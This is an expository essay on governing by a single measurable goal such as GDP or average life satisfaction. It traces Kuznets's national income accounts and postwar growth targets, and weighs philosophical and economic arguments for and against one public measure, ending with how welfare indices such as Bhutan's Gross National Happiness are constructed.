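# Governing a society by a single measurable goal: how such goals are defined, entrenched and revised

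## What it means to govern a society by one measure

Governing a society by a single measurable goal means picking one quantity, such as national income or average reported life satisfaction, and making its increase the purpose of public policy. In the most thorough version, "better" means only "more of this quantity". Governing this way requires a polity, which is a politically organised society with institutions that can make and enforce collective decisions. It also requires a measure, which is a quantity computed from observations by a stated procedure. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, has come closer to this role than most numbers. It descends from national income estimates that the economist Simon Kuznets prepared for the United States Senate during the Great Depression. Kuznets attached warnings that many later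 users ignored.

### How national income became a goal

In 1932 Senator Robert La Follette introduced a resolution directing the Department of Commerce to report on the national income. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), he believed federal spending could bring the country out of the Depression, but deciding where to spend required more information than the government then collected. The department hired Kuznets from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute. The acknowledgments in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) name him as the person in full charge of the work and responsible for the text, so the warnings in it are his own.

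In *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) started with the market value of all commodities and personal services produced in a year, then subtracted the raw materials and the wear on equipment used to produce them. He called the remainder national income produced. He also calculated national income paid out, which covers only what individuals received as wages, salaries, dividends, interest and the like, and so leaves out whatever businesses saved or lost. From 1929 to 1932, income paid out fell by 40 per cent, from $81.1 billion to $48.9 billion, while income produced fell by 53 per cent, from $83.0 billion to $39.4 billion. After roughly adjusting for falling prices, Kuznets thought that the purchasing power of income paid out might have dropped by 25 per cent, and the volume of income produced by 30 to 40 per cent. Careful work could therefore support the answer that the economy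 had shrunk by a quarter, two fifths or more than half, depending on the measure.

Kuznets expected people to misuse his estimates of national income. In his report's opening chapter, which Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* quotes at length, he listed things that the total omits, including the unpaid work of family members and illegal trades such as bootlegging. *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2012) explains that he thought housework belonged in the total in principle, once economists could agree on a precise way to estimate it. He also warned that a single figure suggests more precision than the thing it measures has. He thought the danger was greater with national income because opposing social groups fight over it and an oversimplified argument often wins. He expected people to infer from a 30 per cent fall in income that welfare had fallen by 30 per cent, or that a country with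 twice the income of another was twice as well off. The International Panel on Social Progress, or IPSP (2026), quotes his warning that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". The distribution of income also troubled him, since market prices give a dollar's worth of jewellery the same weight as a dollar's worth of bread, whoever buys them.

The Second World War gave officials a different reason to want a total. In early 1942 they needed to know how much military production the economy could support. Kane recounts that many analysts took the national income expected for 1943, about $110 billion, subtracted the planned $56 billion of defence spending, and compared the remaining $54 billion with the $81 billion left over in 1941, which implied that civilian uses would have to shrink by a third. Milton Gilbert, who by then directed the Commerce Department's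 estimates, objected that the defence figure was in market prices, while national income left out business taxes and depreciation. His alternative, gross national product (GNP), included both, and it made a more aggressive war programme look feasible. (GNP counts what a country's residents produce anywhere, while GDP, which later replaced it as the headline figure, counts production inside the country's borders.) After the war, the Employment Act of 1946 gave the federal government a role in smoothing the business cycle, and GNP became its working tool for doing so.

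Raising output is a different aim from smoothing it. Schmelzer's *The Hegemony of Growth* (2016) dates the worldwide pursuit of economic expansion to the late 1940s and early 1950s, and traces it to the war, the reconstruction of Europe and competition with the Soviet bloc. In August 1951 the governments of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation agreed to expand Western Europe's total production by 25 per cent over five years (the declaration is reproduced in a Council of Europe document). Ten years later ministers of its successor, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), set their twenty countries a collective target of 50 per cent growth in real GNP between 1960 and 1970. The United States had proposed the target, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer told the Commons that it had the British government's full support (his statement and the full communiqué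 are in Hansard, 1961, the record of British parliamentary debates). In a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, the political scientist Philipp Lepenies described positive GDP growth as the goal of every government and GDP as the universal indicator of development and wellbeing (Lepenies, 2016).

### Evidence, target, definition

*The Measurement of Economic and Social Performance* (Moss 1973) came out of a conference on the national accounts that economists planned in late 1969. Moss wrote in the introduction that critics at the time were attacking GNP both as a goal of national effort and as a measuring rod. It helps to distinguish these two uses of a number, because a measure can be faulty even if nobody pursues what it measures, and an accurate measure can still be a bad goal.

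Those who govern may use a measure as evidence. The senators of 1934 had a figure for the fall in income, but they also had breadlines, bank failures and letters from constituents. If the figure had conflicted with everything else they knew, they could have discounted it. Few people object to using GDP this way. According to the International Environment Forum, even the United Nations expert group on going "beyond GDP" proposed in November 2025 to complement GDP rather than replace it as a measure of economic activity.

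A number becomes a target when institutions are instructed to reach or raise it, or rewarded for doing so. Most targets are proxies for something people value but find harder to observe. Governments pursue output, for example, partly because they cannot directly observe how well people live. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become a less reliable measure of what it stood for once institutions are under pressure to improve it.

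A number serves as a definition when a polity takes "better" to mean that the number is higher. The measure is then the polity's welfare function, a rule that scores a society's condition with a single number. A polity that governs this way assumes that the formula settles what a good society is, whereas economists routinely use welfare functions to think clearly about policy without assuming this.

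Suppose a city spreads outward until most of its workers spend two hours a day commuting. They buy more fuel, train tickets and childcare, so national income goes up. Kuznets called such purchases "regrettable necessities" and thought an ideal measure of economic welfare would treat them as costs of production. A worker then complains that the number rose and things got worse. If national income is a target, this is a criticism, and it may well be true. The minister has to answer it by disputing the facts about commuting or by pointing to a gain that outweighs the lost hours. If neither answer works, the minister has a reason to change the target. But if national income is the definition of better, the worker's complaint is a contradiction, because any rise in national income is an improvement by definition, and the minister has nothing about commuting to investigate.

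The worker can still argue that the statisticians added up wrongly or that the polity has defined "better" badly. The second objection makes sense in ordinary language, but it appeals to an idea of a good life that has no place in official reasoning, and no institution has the job of hearing it unless the polity has kept some procedure for reopening the definition. Surveys, death rates and petitions can all be used as evidence against a target, but they count against a definition only to the extent that the formula includes them.

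The two arrangements may look alike from the outside for years, because nobody has to say which one is in force as long as the number and people's lives improve together. Observers can tell them apart when the number rises amid visible misery, by whether officials treat that as a problem.

By that test, GDP has mostly been a target. The OECD ministers of 1961 justified growth as a way to raise living standards, keep employment high and give more aid to poorer countries. People who equate growth with betterment don't need such reasons. Statisticians separate the two even more firmly, routinely advising that GDP is not a direct measure of wellbeing. The United Nations repeats this advice in a draft chapter of the System of National Accounts, the international manual for computing GDP, but concedes there that people widely use GDP as an indicator of wellbeing anyway. Schmelzer lists four assumptions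 that sustained the priority of growth: that GDP adequately measures economic activity, that growth cures a great range of social problems, that growth is essentially unlimited under the right policies, and that growth is practically the same as progress, wellbeing or national power, or else a necessary means to them. The last combines two assumptions. Calling growth "a necessary means" leaves GDP a proxy that can be corrected, while calling it "practically the same as" these goals comes close to a definition, and politicians who promise growth seldom have to say which they mean.

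Defining a statistic can involve value judgements, but making it the measure of a better society takes a further decision, which statisticians have no authority to make. Kuznets held that nobody can measure an "end product" of the economy without first assigning the economy an end, and that the choice of end is subjective. He chose the net value of the goods and services that individuals receive. Gilbert wanted to keep such judgements to a minimum, so he defined final product by the type of purchaser, which meant that government purchases were included without any ruling on whether they did anyone good. Kuznets complained that this made the result a tautology, because public spending would raise measured growth whether or not it raised anybody's welfare. Yet both men were defining output, and each could have said without contradiction that output had risen in a bad year.

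### Quantities, levels and constraints

The instruction "govern by national income" is still ambiguous. A society might want national income to be as high as possible, or it might want to reach a certain level and be satisfied with that. It might also treat the number as a constraint, a limit that policy may not cross however much the target would gain. A debt ceiling is a constraint of this kind, though constraints don't have to be numerical, and a right not to be tortured is also one.

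A polity might have three programmes to choose from (the figures here are invented). The first builds dams and raises national income by 60 per cent over ten years, but requires the state to clear villages without the residents' consent. The second builds factories and raises income by 52 per cent. The third shortens the working week and still raises income by 45 per cent. If the polity wants the largest possible income, it builds the dams. If its goal is growth of at least 50 per cent, the dams and the factories both qualify, and it can choose between them on other grounds, including the fate of the villages. If it wants the largest income but recognises a right against forced removal, it builds the factories. It might choose the shorter week only if it set a lower target or counted leisure in the measure.

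The example shows why the form of a goal can matter as much as its content. If the goal is to reach a set level, a government that has reached it can pursue the things the measure omits. If the goal is to raise a quantity without limit, any sacrifice of an unmeasured good is justified when it adds to the total, unless a constraint forbids it. Whoever drafts the constraints then has the difficult task of naming in advance every kind of harm that pursuing the goal might cause.

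On paper, the OECD target of 1961 was a level to reach, equivalent to growth of about 4.1 per cent a year, a little slower than the 4.6 per cent implied by the 1951 declaration. The ministers also wanted stable prices, and they called a proper balance of external payments a condition for fulfilling the target. A constraint in the strict sense holds even when breaking it would permanently raise the measure being targeted. The ministers' conditions were not quite constraints in this sense, because the communiqué justified them largely on the grounds that inflation and payments deficits would spoil the growth or its benefits.

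A target set at a fixed level can also become limitless if governments keep renewing it. Western Europe's governments aimed to raise output by 25 per cent by 1956, and many of them then aimed for 50 per cent by 1970. Positive growth, the goal that Lepenies attributes to every government, is modest in any single year but has no limit over a century, because each year's output must exceed the last.

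### How hard a goal is to change

Under the formal rules, the ministers who set the 1961 target could have dropped it at a later meeting, but other goals are harder to drop. Entrenchment is anything that makes a rule or goal harder to change than an ordinary decision. The most obvious form is legal, such as a constitution that requires a two-thirds vote for amendment, but habits and careers can entrench a goal too. Schmelzer argues that economists became indispensable to governments because they could measure, model and steer growth, and that their standing in turn strengthened growth as a priority. An international manual also makes a measure somewhat harder to change, since a country that computes its output differently from everyone else can't easily compare it with theirs.

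Much of what becomes entrenched could have been different. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on earlier events that could have gone another way, and GNP's treatment of government spending looks like an example. Gilbert settled how to count that spending while planning for a war, and a longer peace might have favored Kuznets's version.

Value lock-in would make a goal far harder to change than ordinary entrenchment does. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on the website of the research organisation Forethought, uses the term for an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it, typically for millions of years. The report links lock-in to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human, because such systems could preserve a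 goal exactly and keep acting on it. Reformers facing an entrenched goal know roughly what votes, money or patience they need and sometimes get them, but after lock-in hardly anyone with the power to change the goal would ever want to.

No government has come close to basing every decision on GDP, and few have done so with any single number, even for a while. The OECD ministers listed growth, aid and trade as three objectives, and added that the gains from higher productivity should be fairly distributed. The evidence therefore comes from partial cases: officials whose careers depended on one figure, governments that wrote a numerical limit into law, and countries that pursued growth hard while voters still cared about other things. The pure case comes from thought experiments. The most developed is futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's design for a system in which voters define a measure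 of welfare and the government adopts the policies that traders in betting markets expect to raise it.

Governments that pursue a target alongside other aims are an unreliable guide to government by a single measure, which could be worse or better than their record suggests. Their other aims probably limit the damage from a bad target, which would make government by one measure worse. But those aims also give officials excuses for missing the target and cover for manipulating it, and a society with only one number to watch might monitor it better.

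## Arguments for and against a single public goal

A government that pursues several goals still has to decide what to do when they conflict. The main argument for a single goal starts from that fact and runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments have to trade goods off against each other.
2. Consistent trade-offs amount to a single ranking of outcomes.
3. A government is more accountable if the public can see its ranking than if the ranking stays hidden.
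4. So a government should state its ranking and choose whatever comes highest on it.

Governments make trade-offs. A health minister who refuses to put a price on human life still turns down some drugs as too expensive, and a transport minister who has never thought about how much a life is worth still leaves some dangerous bends without barriers.

The case for consistency is clearest when only one good is at stake. Suppose, using invented figures, that road barriers prevent one death for every £2 million spent, while hospitals could prevent one for every £200,000. Moving £2 million from barriers to hospitals would then prevent ten deaths and allow one. In 1996 the health policy researchers Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year by redistributing the roughly $21 billion it was spending on 185 life-saving measures.

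Similar reasoning applies to choices between different kinds of goods. A government that spends £1 million to save a wood, but won't spend £1 million to save a life, has in effect put the wood above the life, and a citizen can ask whether it meant to. If a government removed every conflict of this kind and could compare any two outcomes, its choices would follow a single ranking of outcomes from worst to best. If the list of outcomes were finite, anyone could give better outcomes higher numbers and describe the government as maximising that number.

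But this number only records a ranking that somebody has already made. National income and average life satisfaction are instead calculated from observations, so governing by either requires the further premise that the measure rises when society's condition improves and falls when it worsens. The four steps above don't include that premise, and much of the dispute is about whether any real measure satisfies it.

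The economist Richard Layard argued in *Why wellbeing should be the goal of policy* (2022) that policymakers with several objectives must have some view about which matter most, and that they should make it explicit by applying one overarching criterion. A government could instead make its priorities explicit by publishing an index that combines its objectives with fixed weights. Layard and De Neve reply in *The Case for Wellbeing* (2023) that only a single objective can determine the weights. That conclusion seems hasty, because a parliament could bargain over the weights and reach a compromise without anybody agreeing on an underlying objective.

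### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that people often cite in support of adding up welfare. It concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a known probability for each. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences fit expected utility theory. An economist can therefore give every outcome a utility number for that person, who prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
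- Society's ranking of lotteries fits expected utility theory too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, society is also indifferent (this is called Pareto indifference).

It follows that social welfare, W, is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

If society also prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, the weights can all be positive.

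The proof works by mixing lotteries. Pareto indifference means that two lotteries with the same expected utility for each person must have the same social value, so social value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between lotteries P and Q, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities from P and Q, and social value is likewise halfway between its values for P and Q. With a biased coin, both are averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. Social value must therefore be a weighted sum of individual expected utilities plus a constant, because no other function averages this way for every mixture.

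Harsanyi assumed that society has a complete and coherent ranking, so the theorem can't persuade anyone who doubts this. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to society at all. If two patients have equal claims to one dose of medicine and society is indifferent about who gets it, the theory requires society to be indifferent between giving the dose directly to one patient and tossing a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. Defenders can reply that having had a fair chance is part of the outcome, but this makes outcomes harder to describe and utilities harder to measure. The theorem also requires everyone to accept the same probabilities, but voters who disagree about a policy often disagree about what it will do.

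Accepting all the assumptions still doesn't provide a measurable target. Utility here is a number inferred from a person's preferences among gambles, and its scale is arbitrary. If an economist multiplied all of Ann's utilities by a hundred and divided her weight by a hundred, W would rank everything the same way. The theorem therefore can't show that people count equally unless something else makes Ann's units comparable with Ben's.

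A survey answer of 7 out of 10 is not a utility in Harsanyi's sense. In *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, Layard and De Neve (2023) compare two people whose wellbeing is 8 and 2 with two people who both have 5. Both pairs add up to 10. But egalitarians argue that people are averse to the risk of a bad life, in which case each extra point of wellbeing adds less utility than the one before. If utility were the square root of wellbeing, for instance, the unequal pair would total about 4.2 and the equal pair about 4.5. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how utility relates to wellbeing, so a statistician can't use it to decide whether to publish total wellbeing or total utility.

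### What the advocates propose

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, made the greatest happiness of the greatest number the measure of right and wrong in *A Fragment on Government* (1776). In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he explained how a legislator would apply it. The legislator estimates how intense, lasting, certain and near each pleasure and pain would be, and whether it would lead to others, then adds up the results for everyone affected. Bentham didn't expect legislators to do this sum before every decision, only to keep it in view. He conceded in a manuscript that adding one person's happiness to another's was like adding apples to pears, but he thought political reasoning would come to a standstill without such addition.

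In *Utilitarianism*, a 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber, John Q argues that the early utilitarians proposed a philosophy for public policy, and that Henry Sidgwick turned it into a theory of individual conduct in 1874. This answers one common complaint, that utilitarianism requires parents to care no more for their own children than for strangers, since a treasury can count all citizens equally without requiring parents to do so. Layard and De Neve also want individuals to aim at everyone's wellbeing, but their argument about government does not depend on this.

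Layard and De Neve treat wellbeing as the ultimate good. They argue that people can usually explain why health or income is good by describing how it affects their experience of life, but nobody can give or needs a further reason why feelings matter. Their main measure is how satisfied people say they are with their lives in surveys, on a scale from 0 to 10. They call it democratic because each citizen decides how much work, family or health should count towards the score.

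*A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) shows how a finance ministry might use these answers. Elected politicians decide how much to spend in total. Officials then rank programmes by the extra happiness they produce per pound and fund them in that order until the money runs out. The happiness per pound of the last programme funded becomes the cut-off that every other programme has to beat.

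Estimates for Britain suggest that recovering fully from depression raises a person's score on a 0–10 life-satisfaction scale by 0.71 points, becoming unemployed lowers it by 0.46, and doubling household income raises it by about 0.14. Suppose a course of therapy costs £1,000 and cures one patient in two, while a job scheme costs £4,000 for each person it puts into work (the costs and the cure rate are invented). If the benefits last a year, therapy yields about 0.36 points per £1,000 and the job scheme about 0.12. A ministry that requires at least 0.2 points per £1,000 would fund the therapy and drop the job scheme. An official who thinks work has value beyond satisfaction cannot include that value in the calculation.

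Frijters and colleagues expect this method to move money towards mental health. In the British data they use, diagnosed depression and anxiety account for 46 per cent of the explained differences in adult life satisfaction, and income for 10 per cent. But only 19 per cent of all the differences are explained, and the size of a problem doesn't show how cheaply a government can reduce it.

The economist Tyler Cowen proposes a different single goal in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He argues that a society should maximise its sustainable rate of growth, with nearly absolute human rights as strict constraints. He wants to grow "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, household production and environmental amenities to the output that GDP covers. He makes growth central because it compounds. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year multiplies about nineteenfold in a century, compared with about sevenfold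 at 2 per cent, and Cowen sees no good reason to care less about people because they will live later.

### Goods that resist a common scale

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin denied that all values can be measured on one scale. He thought that liberty and equality can each be worth having for its own sake and still conflict, and that people who give up some of one for the other may lose something of value even when they choose well. He objected to treating moral decisions as "an operation which a slide-rule could, in principle, perform".

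If Berlin is right, a government can make reasonable trade-offs without a complete ranking. Suppose a city could use a site for either a concert hall or a nature reserve, and its councillors judge neither to be better. The architect then improves the hall's seats. If the two options had been exactly equal, the hall would now be better. But the councillors may still judge neither to be better, in which case the options were never equal and scores on a single scale cannot represent the councillors' judgements. The city will still choose one, but it would be a mistake to infer a hidden ranking from that choice.

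Layard and De Neve answer that such goods do share a scale, because what makes each of them good is its effect on people's experience. Some evidence on whether people choose as if this were true comes from a 2012 survey by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, described by Frijters and colleagues. Benjamin and colleagues asked people which of two lives would make them happier and which they would choose. In all but one of 17 scenarios, no more than a quarter of people chose the life they thought would make them less happy. Among students, predicted happiness explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding eleven other considerations, such as control over one's life and a sense of purpose, raised this only to 41 per cent.

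These results count against the idea that happiness is one minor aim among many. Berlin could still object that the choices were hypothetical and concerned people's own lives, while his hardest cases involve giving up one person's liberty for another's security. A minority also knowingly chose the less happy option, as one would expect if some people value other things for their own sake.

Cowen accepts that there are many values and tries to avoid weighing them against each other. He expects a society that grows faster for long enough to do better on nearly all of them, so the weights hardly matter. His argument depends largely on whether growth improves most of what people value. Layard and De Neve report that average happiness in the United States has not risen since the 1950s, despite enormous economic growth. Cowen responds that people raise their standards for calling themselves happy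 as they get richer. Either the surveys are a poor guide to long-run progress, as his response implies, or growth is a poor guide to happiness. Since growth and happiness are the two leading candidates for a single goal, this is a reason to be careful about making either official.

In sections 83 and 84 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued against organizing an individual's life around a "dominant end", an aim to which a person subordinates everything else. Some philosophers had thought that rational choice needs such an end, because otherwise people have no way to settle conflicts between their aims. Rawls replied that people can choose rationally among plans that contain many aims, and that putting one aim above all others usually strikes us as mad. He held that a person is happy when a rational plan of life is going well and seems likely to continue to (Reidy 2014, *Dominant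 end theories*). He thought pleasure also fails as a dominant end, because there are different kinds of agreeable feeling, and comparing them raises the same problem as comparing aims.

Advocates of life satisfaction have a good reply to part of this, which is that their measure doesn't require anybody to pursue satisfaction. A nun, a gambler and a trade unionist can each rate their lives by their own standards, much as Rawls would want, and only the government has to care about the average rating.

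There is still the difficulty of which kind of feeling to measure. Layard and De Neve reproduce a study of about 900 Texan women who reconstructed the previous day hour by hour. The women enjoyed watching television more than looking after their children. Frijters and colleagues criticise this hour-by-hour method because it produces unlikely results, such as that unemployment doesn't make people unhappy. That is sensible, but it relies on knowing that unemployment is bad before any survey has confirmed it. In *What should be the goal of public policies?*, Durand (2020), then chief statistician of the OECD, also distinguishes life evaluations from emotional experiences and concludes that life evaluation should not be the sole criterion for policy.

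### Who would hold the ranking to account

Friedrich Hayek thought that a single ranking would make government less accountable. In the fifth chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that directing a whole economy towards one goal requires a complete code of values, in which every need of every person has its place. He said that no such code exists and that the welfare of millions "cannot be measured on a single scale of less and more". People may agree that the government should plan for the general welfare because the phrase hides their disagreements. He compared them to travellers who commit to a journey together before agreeing where to go. He argued that when parliament fails to settle the details, it hands them to experts, whose preferences then determine the plan.

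Layard and De Neve can reply that nobody in government has to write Hayek's code, because citizens apply their own weights when they answer the survey. Frijters and colleagues don't want central direction of the economy either. Their model is the network of botanical gardens centred on Kew in London, which sent plants to farmers across the British Empire and collected reports on what grew where. Councils and firms would experiment in a similar way, and a central body would publish what worked.

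This answers Hayek's worry about planning better than his worry about experts. Citizens supply the scores, but specialists decide whether the scores can be added and how much of a rise in satisfaction a policy caused. Few voters could check the estimate of 0.46 for unemployment. Frijters and colleagues propose an open list of best estimates that anyone may challenge with a better one. This would at least make the experts' assumptions visible, though mostly to other experts. *Happiness economics as technocracy* (2020), a reply to them, rejects the assumption that wellbeing policy should be technocratic and centralised, and favours participatory policy that is sensitive to context. Robin Hanson's futarchy would make policy somewhat more participatory by letting voters define the measure.

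When a minister publishes the weights behind a decision, opponents can challenge them, but a law that makes life satisfaction the only admissible ground for a decision removes most of the arguments opponents could use against it.

### Maximising as the business of the state

Some critics would object even if everyone agreed on the ranking. Michael Oakeshott, an English political philosopher, distinguished two ways of understanding a state. In a civil association, citizens share laws that regulate how they pursue their own purposes. An enterprise association exists to achieve a common purpose, as a firm or an expedition does. People may freely join an enterprise, but they can't easily leave a state, so a state run as an enterprise forces them to serve a purpose they did not choose. Oakeshott called this kind of government "telocracy" and considered war the clearest case of it, because war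 reduces the many things a society values almost to one (*Michael Oakeshott on the Rule of Law and the Liberal Order*, Law & Liberty).

Advocates can point out that, as Oakeshott himself held, actual states mix the two kinds of association. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* concludes that the civil condition leaves ample room for welfare concerns in practice. A government can build hospitals without treating its citizens as staff. Layard and De Neve argue that because freedom matters a great deal for wellbeing, a government pursuing wellbeing will restrain itself and, where possible, offer opportunities that people can refuse.

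That restraint lasts only as long as the statistics support it. In the international comparison that Frijters and colleagues present, freedom accounts for 11 per cent of the explained differences in life satisfaction between countries, and income for 49 per cent. A government that took such figures at face value might trade some freedom for enough income. Layard and De Neve also reject natural rights, except the right of each person's feelings to count equally, and treat legal rights as acts designed to promote social welfare. Oakeshott defined telocracy partly by this attitude, in which the rule of law is valuable only as a means to the chosen end. The objection applies less to Cowen's version, because his rights hold whatever happens to growth, but citizens who want a quieter life are still made part of a project of getting richer.

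The economists Bruno Frey and Jana Gallus, who study happiness themselves, accept that life satisfaction surveys work reasonably well while little depends on them. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus 2013) argues that the surveys stop being trustworthy once a government makes the national average its goal. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government then has a reason to report less happiness than she feels, and nobody can prove her answer false.

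A government judged by average life satisfaction could manipulate the result. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, describe several ways to do this that fall short of fraud. Officials could ask about life satisfaction before politics, since the opposite order lowers the scores, or schedule the survey for spring. They could leave out prisoners, and send reminders to contented people who had not replied but not to people in areas of high unemployment. If the average still fell, they could introduce a new index and present it as an improvement. An opposition party would struggle to say what was wrong, because the government could show that it had succeeded by the only agreed standard.

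Frijters and colleagues admit that people can lie about their satisfaction and that survey design can easily be used to manipulate the results. Their main safeguard is to treat life satisfaction as the "current best measure", which challengers can replace. They compare it to the quality-adjusted life year, a measure of years lived in good health, which British health officials adopted in imperfect form and improved over decades. Frey and Gallus suggest an agency as independent as a central bank, but also want governments to use many indicators, because it is harder to falsify all of them in the same direction.

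Frey and Gallus show that governments would have the motive and the means to falsify a happiness index, but they don't document a government that did so. Their evidence comes from other statistics, such as Argentina's official inflation rate of 9.7 per cent at a time when *The Economist* put the true figure near 24 per cent. That example also gives some support to the case for a single goal, because outsiders detected the falsification and no one concluded that countries should stop measuring inflation. But the outsiders could check prices in shops, and there is no comparable way to check how satisfied somebody is. Making the measure replaceable doesn't fully solve the problem either, since a government could replace it with a more flattering one.

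### How much of the argument survives

None of these critics shows that governments can avoid trade-offs. The argument for consistency still holds where the goods are plainly comparable, as when two departments spend money to prevent deaths, and it can justify large changes in policy in those cases. It doesn't establish that a government has, or ought to have, a complete ranking of everything it cares about. The argument for openness still supports requiring governments to publish the reasons and weights behind their decisions, which they can do while using several measures.

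The argument that governments should maximise a single measure works only if some measurable quantity rises exactly when things get better, and continues to do so after officials start pursuing it. Bentham and Layard would supply most of this premise by holding that only happiness is good in itself. A reader who agrees has reason to want something close to their conclusion, but the fact that governments must choose does not show that Bentham and Layard are right about happiness. Even a convinced utilitarian has to worry about whether a survey tracks happiness, and whether it would still do so once officials tried to raise the scores.

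The rest of the argument supports a more modest arrangement. A parliament could require departments to estimate each programme's effect on life satisfaction per pound, and to explain publicly whenever they chose a programme that scored worse. Rights would limit what departments could do, and an independent office would run the survey. Officials would use the estimates as evidence and sometimes as a target, but they would still have to answer a minister who argued that the estimates missed something important.

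## How a measure of the good is written

A parliament that wants departments to report how their programmes affect life satisfaction must first approve a measure. Someone has to decide what to observe, how much each component counts, whose lives to include, how to combine results across people, what period to cover and which office does the calculation. These decisions can change which policy ranks best even when everyone agrees on the facts.

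Suppose a country can choose between three policies, with these invented results:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million | 12 million |
| Income per head | 33,000 | 30,000 | 28,000 |
| Average life satisfaction (0–10) | 6.1 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Total income | 330 billion | 300 billion | 336 billion |
| Total life satisfaction | 61 million | 65 million | 69.6 million |

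A is best by income per head, and B is best by average satisfaction. C is best by both total income and total satisfaction. A voter told only that the government maximises income, or that it maximises wellbeing, can't tell which policy it will adopt.

### What to observe and how much it counts

If parliament cares about both income and satisfaction, it needs an exchange rate between them. Suppose it ranks policies by average satisfaction plus *k* points for every 1,000 of income per head. A beats B only when *k* is above about 0.13. C loses to B on both counts, so no positive *k* puts it first. Statisticians can estimate how much satisfaction people get from income, but the satisfaction scores already include that. Giving income any further weight means judging that it matters for some other reason.

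Bhutan's government has had to make dozens of such judgements. In the late 1970s the country's king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, said that Gross National Happiness was more important than Gross Domestic Product, and government researchers later built an index to measure it. *Gross National Happiness*, a guide from OPHI, a research centre at the University of Oxford, describes the index's nine domains. Health, education and living standards are familiar concerns of any government. The other six are psychological wellbeing, time use, quality of governance, community vitality, cultural diversity and resilience, and ecological diversity and resilience. All nine have equal weights because the designers consider them equally important in themselves. The domains contain 33 indicators in total, and each person is classed as either having enough or not having enough on each indicator.

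The designers therefore had to decide 33 times what "enough" means. Ura, who led the work, gives some of the thresholds in an article for the newspaper *Kuensel*: an income of 1.5 times the poverty line, eight hours of sleep, and health that the person rates "very good" on a four-point scale. Some thresholds follow international or national standards. For others, such as how often a person should feel positive emotions, the researchers found no precedent and relied on value judgements, which they discussed with officials and villagers.

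Weights vary more within domains than between them. According to the table in Ura (2012), *An Extensive Analysis of GNH Index*, life satisfaction makes up a third of psychological wellbeing, or about 3.7 per cent of the whole index. Sleep makes up half of time use, or about 5.6 per cent, so sleeping enough counts for one and a half times as much as being satisfied with one's life. People's ratings of their own health count for only 1.1 per cent. The designers gave most subjective answers low weights because people's standards may shift as roads, electricity and schooling reach them, so the same answer could mean something different ten years later. Ura and three co-authors concede that "the final choice of weights is arbitrary" and recommend treating each weight as a range. They also tested whether some of their results held under different weights.

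A government could avoid most of this by measuring only life satisfaction, which Layard and De Neve want to make the goal of policy. But adding up people's answers assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and that going from 4 to 5 is as large a change as going from 8 to 9. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches how to improve wellbeing, set out both assumptions in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* and found little evidence on either.

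The second assumption has some indirect support. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Oswald, 2022) relates people's ratings of their feelings to what they do, using about 700,000 observations from several countries. The relationship was close to a straight line, as one would expect if people space the numbers evenly. But two people could both space their numbers evenly and still start from different places, so this is weaker evidence that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

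### Whose lives count

Policy C leads to two million more people than A or B. Suppose they are children whom their parents would not otherwise have had. A parliament that counts everyone who will live under each policy includes them. It could instead count only the ten million who will exist whichever policy it chooses, but the table doesn't give their average satisfaction under C. If the extra two million averaged 1.8, the original ten million would average 6.6 under C, which is higher than their average under B. If the extra two million averaged 5.8, the original ten million would too, and they would be worse off than under A or B.

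Averages and totals both give odd results when the population can change. A government judged by average satisfaction scores higher whenever its least satisfied citizens emigrate, even if they are no happier abroad. If it is judged by total satisfaction instead, it can raise its score by adding people, even when crowding makes everyone else less satisfied, as long as the newcomers add more to the total than the others lose.

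One common repair is to count satisfaction only above a neutral point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Someone at 6.5 then adds 6.5 minus the neutral point, and someone below the neutral point subtracts from the total. If the neutral point is N, the totals for B and C in millions are:

B = 10 × (6.5 − N) = 65 − 10N

C = 12 × (5.8 − N) = 69.6 − 12N

The two totals are equal when N is 2.3. C has the higher total when N is below that, and B does when N is above it. If B's ten million people stayed at 6.5 and two million more joined them at 2.3, the population would have exactly C's average. Choosing C over B therefore has the same effect on the total as adding two million lives at 2.3. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a life at 2.3 is good.

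*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates of the neutral point. They range from 0.56 to 6.05, with an average of 2.82, or 2.58 if larger surveys count for more. Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. Seventy people in Ghana and Kenya put the point at which life becomes worse than dying at 0.56. Seventy-nine people in Britain put the point at which life is no longer worth living at 1.26, but when the same researchers asked 128 others where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance, the answer was 5.30. A further group put the minimum acceptable level for living an extra year at 6.05.

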